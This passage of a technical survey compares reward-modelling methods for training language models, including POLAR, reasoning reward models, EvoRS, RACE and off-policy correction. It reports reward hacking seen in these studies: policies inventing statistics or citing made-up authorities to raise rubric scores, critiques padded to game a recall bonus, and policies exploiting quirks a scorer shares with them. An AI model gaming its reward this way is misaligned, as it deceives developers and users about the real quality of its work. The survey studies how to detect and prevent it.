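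They first compared sources by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each:

| Source of pairs | Choices by chatbot users | Objectively correct answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, all subjects | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

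The model trained only on mathematics questions did about as well on general preferences as the one trained on every subject, and better than models trained on the broad discussions on Quora and Reddit. This is direct evidence against the idea that a reward model from one domain must generalise poorly. Some narrow datasets do transfer poorly, though. Llama 2's safety reward model was barely better than chance at judging helpfulness. The quality of the votes may matter more than the range of subjects.

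With more training data, models of all sizes became better at spotting well-written answers with errors or irrelevant content, but only the largest improved consistently on questions with definite answers. No model size improved steadily on matters of taste.

Wang and colleagues suggest that conflicts over style are partly responsible. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Further training improved its accuracy when the shorter answer was preferred without reducing it when the longer one was, so the model came to depend less on length. Some judges favour long answers on matters of taste, and a model that stops favouring long answers scores lower against their judgments.

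Developers would normally use the result as a starting point and fine-tune it on their own preference data. With about 7,000 comparisons, this starting point raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics pairs from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy from 79.4% to 83.0%, and most other gains were under two points. In a GRPO run with a 32-billion-parameter policy, the extra training raised the in-house score for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1 and for code from 56.6 to 64.5, but the public AlpacaEval score barely changed.

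The votes cost nothing to collect, whereas labeling 15 million pairs at 67 cents each would cost $10 million. The data contains about 30 billion tokens, so by the six-operation rule, one training pass with the 72-billion-parameter model takes about 9,000 GPU-hours, or $45,000. Scoring with that model also costs about nine times as much as with an 8-billion-parameter one.

### Learning to tell language models apart

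Dou and colleagues removed preferences from the first stage altogether. In their method, POLAR, one language model continues a passage twice and another continues it once. The reward model reads the passage with two continuations at a time and learns to give a higher score when both came from the same model:

loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) )

where A₁ and A₂ come from one model and B from the other. The texts came from 184 models and training checkpoints. In a second stage, people ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. With the best response as the reference, the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, it scores the policy's response by how closely it matches a reference answer, so every training prompt needs one.

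On a benchmark of human preferences, the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model was right on 81.0% of science and technology pairs, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. The gap looks like a triumph for the new pretraining, but versions without it also did well on this test. Dou and colleagues measured the contribution of each part more usefully by training the same 8-billion-parameter policy with different reward models and averaging 20 benchmarks:

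| Reward model, 7 billion parameters | Policy's average |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.5 |
| Trained on the human rankings only | 59.7 |
| The same, with reference answers | 60.8 |
| The same, with POLAR pretraining (complete method) | 63.2 |

Of the 6.7 points gained, nearly half came from ordinary training on the human rankings, 2.4 from pretraining, and about 1.0 from the reference answers. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the reference answers left its average unchanged at 56.4, so the reward model did more than help the policy copy those answers.

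POLAR's gains extended to all four policies tested and all six groups of tasks, including mathematics and code. But pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took 912 GPUs 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. At $5 per GPU-hour, that costs about $800,000, nearly a hundred times the estimate for the largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model. This figure excludes the cost of generating 3.6 trillion tokens of text and paying people to rank the responses. Dou and colleagues released their models, so other developers pay only for scoring, reference answers and any further fine-tuning.

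### Reasoning before scoring

An ordinary reward model uses the same amount of computing on every response of a given length, however hard the question is. The models in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), called RRMs, compare two responses and write out their reasoning before choosing one. They are trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for choosing the response labeled as better and −1 otherwise, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

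Its developers trained the 7-billion-parameter RRM on general preference data, without the verified mathematics pairs they used for a larger version. Given 32 solutions to each problem in a sample from MATH, it picked a correct one 82.0% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that gives a score directly. Much of this advantage probably comes from the RRM's underlying language model, which had already learned mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and could often solve the problem itself.

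*Reward Reasoning Model* also includes a fairer comparison, with judges that had the same starting models and training data but gave their verdicts without reasoning. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench:

| Judge | Reasoning | Safety | Hard chat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct verdict | 79.5% | 85.5% | 69.7% | 80.2% |
| 7B, reasons first | 90.0% | 80.7% | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| 32B, direct verdict | 90.9% | 89.5% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
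| 32B, reasons first | 98.3% | 90.7% | 81.1% | 91.2% |

Writing out the reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and code, which make up the reasoning category. In the other categories it made little difference or lowered accuracy, by 4.8 points on safety for the smaller judge and 4.0 points on hard chat for the larger one.

RRMs take a lot of computing to use in reinforcement learning because they only compare pairs of responses. For each group of eight responses, the developers matched every response against four random opponents, for a total of 32 written comparisons, and turned the results into Elo ratings to use as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with the 32-billion-parameter RRM. If each comparison is as long as one response, the RRM writes four times as much text as the policy and is over four times as large, so judging the responses takes about 18 times as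 much computing as generating them.

The policy improved steadily on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of multiple-choice questions, without any answer key in training. No other tests were reported for that run, so any damage to conversation or code would not have been detected. The 32-billion-parameter RRM was also the judge used to train the policy that collapsed in the *R-Align* experiment.

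## Changing the reward model during training

RLAR can add scorers to its library during a run, but the reward models in that library stay fixed. Other methods update the scorer itself. Some need new labels from humans, some need them from a language model, and some need none.

The most direct way to keep a reward model accurate is to collect new human labels on the kind of responses the policy now writes. Anthropic and Meta both did this roughly every week, but it takes time and money. At 67 cents each, Anthropic's 22,000 new comparisons would have cost about $15,000.

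### Comparing new critiques with old human ones

One way to get more use out of human labels is to have a language model compare the policy's latest output with something people wrote earlier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their policy is itself a generative reward model, which reads two responses, writes a critique of them and names the better one.

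The simplest reward would be 1 for naming the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise, but a model choosing between only two responses is often right by luck. When Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right response, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, as judged by how well the critique matched the human annotators' reasons. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 44%. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for a good critique, given only if the model named the right response.

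For pairs from HelpSteer3, GPT-5 mini compared the policy's main points with the annotators' written reasons. Most of the 164,000 training pairs had no written reasons, so a second network, the MetaRM, learned to predict the bonus for them.

In the online version, each training step starts by updating the MetaRM. The policy writes new critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs, GPT-5 mini compares them with the human reasons, and the MetaRM trains on the results before it scores critiques of the other pairs. The same human reasons can be used to label any number of new critiques.

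Wang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of a frozen MetaRM and an updated one through training. The two started out about equally accurate, but the frozen one gradually deteriorated while the updated one held steady, much as PRIME's step scorer did in mathematics. The policy trained with the updated MetaRM also did better on benchmarks. The frozen model's decline is some of the most direct evidence that a fixed scorer loses accuracy during a run, although the study measured accuracy by Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparison with the human reasons, not by new human verdicts.

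Scoring critiques improved results modestly overall. The 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 61.6% on seven tests without the bonus and 63.4% with it. (The paper gives 64.8% for the latter, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) Updating the reward model also did not remove the need to define the label carefully. When the bonus depended on recall, the share of the human points that the critique mentioned, it tended to cause reward hacking, presumably because a critique can score well by listing every conceivable fault. The final version used F1, which also penalises extra points.

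### Three ways a rubric fails

For creative writing and roleplay, developers often have a language model score each response against a rubric, or list of criteria. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes three failures that can develop as the policy changes. The first is reward hacking, such as inventing statistics to raise the score. The second is a coverage failure, where the policy starts writing responses with faults that no criterion mentions. In the third, the scores for responses to the same prompt become too similar to distinguish between them.

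How the judge produces scores partly determines whether they bunch together. Li and colleagues rescored responses from the beginning and end of a 120-step run with fixed rubrics. The share of prompts whose responses all received the same score rose from 19% to 53% under a checklist, but fell from 50% to 34% under graded scores between 0 and 1.

The effect of adding a criterion also depends on how the system combines scores. Suppose a response with invented statistics scores 0.8 on each of six criteria, and a developer adds a seventh criterion about evidence, on which the response scores 0.1. The average falls only to 0.70. A penalty that multiplies the original average by 0.5 would lower it to 0.40. In a test on 20 responses that cited made-up authorities, graded scoring gave an average of 0.71, a checklist gave 0.96, and a scorer that deducted points for flaws gave 0.42.

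### How EvoRS revises its reward

EvoRS can change the criteria, the scoring method and the rule for combining scores. It starts with one graded rubric, which a 27-billion-parameter language model applies to every response. Every five training steps, an agent based on GPT-5.4 reads recent responses and their scores, looks for a failure and proposes several limited changes.

The current reward and each proposed version then score the same recent responses. EvoRS adopts the version that best fixes the failure without changing scores that were already sound, and keeps the current reward if no version is better. The reward stays fixed until the next review.

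At step 25 of one writing run, for instance, the agent found that scores barely differed between responses and that some responses contained template text, such as placeholders and visible word counts. It tightened three of the six criteria. On 48 recent responses, the standard deviation of the scores rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.073.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 120 steps with each of several rewards. Three language models scored the quality of the results from 0 to 100, and a separate audit counted responses that showed reward hacking or had serious faults that a reward might miss.

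| Reward during training | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking | Roleplay: quality | Roleplay: hacking | Roleplay: missed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% | 18.0% |
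| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% | 10.0% |

In writing, EvoRS raised quality by 2.1 points, but the better fixed rubric came within half a point of that gain. The case for revision is much stronger in roleplay, where EvoRS raised quality by 4.8 points and both fixed rubrics left the policy slightly worse than before.

The audit also favours EvoRS. The agent could not see the audit's categories, but its guidance named several kinds of hacking to look for, including fabricated authority. If those overlap with the audit's categories, the comparison somewhat overstates EvoRS's advantage.

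Li and colleagues then started a new run with EvoRS's final reward system and kept it fixed from the first step. Quality fell to 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in roleplay, close to the results with the plain fixed rubric. The benefit therefore didn't come just from finding a better rubric. Each revision repaired a fault that the policy had at the time, so the final version may suit a policy that was trained with the earlier versions.

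Another variant, in which the agent could revise only the criteria, reached 56.6 in writing and 61.2 in roleplay. Most of the roleplay gain therefore depended on changing how the system scored responses and combined the scores.

### Updating when scores saturate

EvoRS reviews its reward on a fixed schedule. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which uses response scores to determine when to update. One 8-billion-parameter model alternates between answering prompts as the policy and writing a rubric for each prompt. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores eight responses per prompt against the rubric.

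A group of responses is saturated when its scores have a high average and a standard deviation of at most 0.06. When a moving average of the share of saturated groups reaches a threshold, initially 40%, training switches from the policy to the rubrics. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

Scores can also be equal because the responses are. If a group's responses have nearly the same wording and meaning, RACE ignores the group. If they differ but their scores don't, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and later uses them to train the rubric writer:

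rubric's reward = m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

Here m_old is the gap between the two responses' scores under the old rubric, and m_new is the gap under the new one. If the old scores were 0.82 and 0.80, a new rubric that gives 0.84 and 0.81 gets 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. One that reverses the order, with 0.80 and 0.84, gets −0.8.

Chen and colleagues first measured saturation, the share of groups in which every response gets the same score, in a method that alternates between 50 policy steps and 50 rubric steps. The share was between 27% and 32% up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. Under RACE it stayed between 22% and 29% with no upward trend, though the two measurements used different prompts. The average spread of scores within groups still shrank, from 0.073 to 0.064. In 95.5% of the tied groups, all eight responses scored at least 0.8, so the criteria had usually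 become too easy.

The policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0% on eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3% for fixed alternation and 71.1% for the best of the fixed rubrics. These leads are small, and the baseline scores come from earlier reports. Training against a fixed Skywork reward model gave 63.5%, even though that model scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics with their small judge.

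The average fell to 71.4% when Chen and colleagues switched between phases more often, with targets of 10 policy steps and 5 rubric steps instead of 25 and 12.

### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues, whose 2025 derivation explains why the best fit to the starting policy's responses can be wrong for later ones, propose a remedy that needs no new labels or responses. It reuses the original preference pairs but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the importance weight is

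w = [ π_now(y₁|x) · π_now(y₂|x) ] / [ π_start(y₁|x) · π_start(y₂|x) ]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the pair's loss is multiplied by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. With unlimited data, the weighted average of the Bradley–Terry loss over old pairs equals the ordinary average over pairs from the current policy. Minimising it therefore gives θ*, the best reward-model weights for the current policy's responses.

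The derivation requires a new reward model after every policy update, which would take far too much compute. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset the critic and changed the reference point of the KL penalty from the starting policy to the current one, because they expected the new reward model to be most accurate there.

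They tested the method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, on Reddit summaries, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the gold model. Averaged over three random seeds, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time when trained with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time when trained with the new method on the same number of samples. A Qwen policy's win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on the same task, and gains on chatbot prompts were about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

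### What produced the gain

The importance weights probably contributed little to this. Raw weights are unusable for whole responses because small changes in each token's probability multiply. If the current policy gives every token of two 50-token summaries 20% more probability than the policy that generated them, the pair's weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million. A few pairs would then dominate training. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method also grows in proportion to the largest weight.

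They therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a billion times as likely to write then gets a weight of 1.02, and one that it is a billionth as likely to write gets 0.98. A further adjustment, which compares the current policy with a mixture of both policies, caps the larger weight at 1.002. The weighted dataset is almost the same as the original. The proof that the method finds θ* applies only to the raw weights.

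An ablation with one random seed shows where the improvement came from:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the critic reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Resetting the reference also raised gold scores in the gradient-regularisation experiments described earlier. Lowering β improved ordinary PPO, but not to the level of the full method, so a weaker penalty doesn't explain the whole effect.

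The remaining 4.2 points came with the retrained reward models, but the experiment has no control that retrains the reward model without weights, and retraining alone might help. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models had different quirks even though they were trained on the same labels, so a newly trained model may stop rewarding a quirk that the policy had learned to exploit.

Two other results are evidence against the weights being the cause. The win rate showed no trend as the exponent increased. It was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. Retraining the reward model more often, as the derivation recommends, made the results worse.

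### A moving target

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that frequent retraining did harm because PPO's critic was slow to adjust to each new reward model. Its predictions were poor for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each change. When the reward model changed every 10,000 samples, the critic never had time to adjust, and the policy did much worse.

GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this problem. With any algorithm, though, updating the reward model makes the reward curve harder to interpret. The average score may rise because the policy has improved or because the new reward model gives the same responses higher scores. To address this, EvoRS scores the same responses with both the old and new rewards before making a change.

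### When the policy and the scorer share a mistake

A reward model trained on the policy's own output can also learn the policy's flaws. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method by Lang and colleagues that carries this risk. The policy writes ten responses to a prompt, and a small model groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, the method forms a new training pair, with a response from that group as the preferred one and a response from another group as the rejected one.

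On Reddit summaries, policies trained this way did worse than policies trained with an unchanged reward model. The Pythia policy's win rate was 57.1%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, and the Qwen policy's was 72.8%, compared with 80.5%. The Pythia result varied a lot between seeds. The method's labels favour whatever the policy already does most often, so a habit the policy learned by exploiting the reward model can then receive higher reward.

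RACE has a similar weakness. It rewards a new rubric for widening the score gap between two responses in the same direction as the old rubric, with no external check on whether that direction was right. If the old rubric scored a flattering answer slightly above a plain one, a new rubric gets a higher reward for scoring it far above. In about 5% of the cases that Chen and colleagues examined, the old scores differed by less than 0.025, so the order the new rubric had to preserve was close to arbitrary. The same weights also generate both the answers and the rubrics, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

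None of these studies tracked a policy and its scorer closely enough to detect both converging on the same shortcut, so the size of the risk is unknown. RACE's rubrics did at least identify good responses somewhat better than rubrics from fixed alternation, scoring 49.2% against 46.0% on RewardBench 2. The MetaRM and PRIME are better protected because they keep receiving corrections that the policy can't influence, from human reasons and an answer key respectively.

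### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A policy can perform well even though the reward model trained alongside it has serious faults. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for such faults by freezing the final reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring the new policy's true reward.

McKinney and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot to run, using a reward model learned from preference comparisons. They varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of preference collection, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With longer training, the first policy performed better, but a new policy trained on the resulting reward model performed worse.

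This is probably because a policy that trains for longer produces mostly good running, so the preference data include few comparisons between bad and mediocre movement. The reward model therefore learns little about how to improve the random movements that a new policy starts with. The first policy no longer needed that guidance, because it had passed through the early stages while the reward model was still learning about them.

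A second experiment used a simple world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely left that room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave it very high scores by mistake. Some new policies trained on the reward model went to the outer room for those scores and earned almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first.

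These are small control tasks with computer-generated preferences. A new language-model policy normally starts from a model that already writes fluent text, so the gap between early and late behaviour should be smaller. But the EvoRS experiment with the final reward system was effectively the same test on a language model, and the new policy ended slightly worse at roleplay than it began.

Learned rewards don't always fail this test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose simulation, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than the one used during the correction. The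 paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as that one, which tightly restricts reusing a reward with a stronger policy or a longer run.

### What updating costs

The published figures measure different things, and only some of them compare an updated scorer directly with a fixed one:

| Method | Comparison | Without updating | With updating | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
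| Off-policy correction | Whole run, against ordinary PPO | 549 minutes | 653 minutes | 19% |
| EvoRS | One step, against a fixed task rubric | 511 seconds | 802 seconds | 57% |
| EvoRS | One step, against fixed rubrics for each prompt | 664 seconds | 802 seconds | 21% |
| Online MetaRM, 7B | One step, against no MetaRM | 156 seconds | 196 seconds | 26% |
| Online MetaRM, 32B | One step, against no MetaRM | 655 seconds | 766 seconds | 17% |
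| RACE | Judge calls for 500 policy updates | 256,000 | 461,000 | 80% |

In RACE, 200 rubric updates accompanied 500 policy updates. Each rubric update takes 1,024 judge calls, twice as many as a policy update, so the rubric updates increase the number of judge calls by 80%. The judge is small, so total computing probably increases by much less.

Most of the extra time in EvoRS comes from scoring responses with a more elaborate reward. The agent's reviews add only about 49 seconds per step on average. In the 7-billion-parameter MetaRM experiment, updating the MetaRM and scoring with it together take 41 of the 196 seconds, so updating alone takes less than 41 seconds.

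The two retrainings in off-policy correction took about 14 GPU-hours, or $70 at the earlier rate of $5 per GPU-hour. A 120-step EvoRS run took about 77 GPU-hours more than a run with a fixed task rubric, which adds about $390 plus GPT-5.4 fees. Both cost far less than the estimated $15,000 for Anthropic's 22,000 new human comparisons, but neither adds new human judgement.

A developer would probably also have to revise the reward model again for each new policy. A fixed reward model can train any number of policies without being retrained, but the final EvoRS reward worked poorly for a policy that started afresh.
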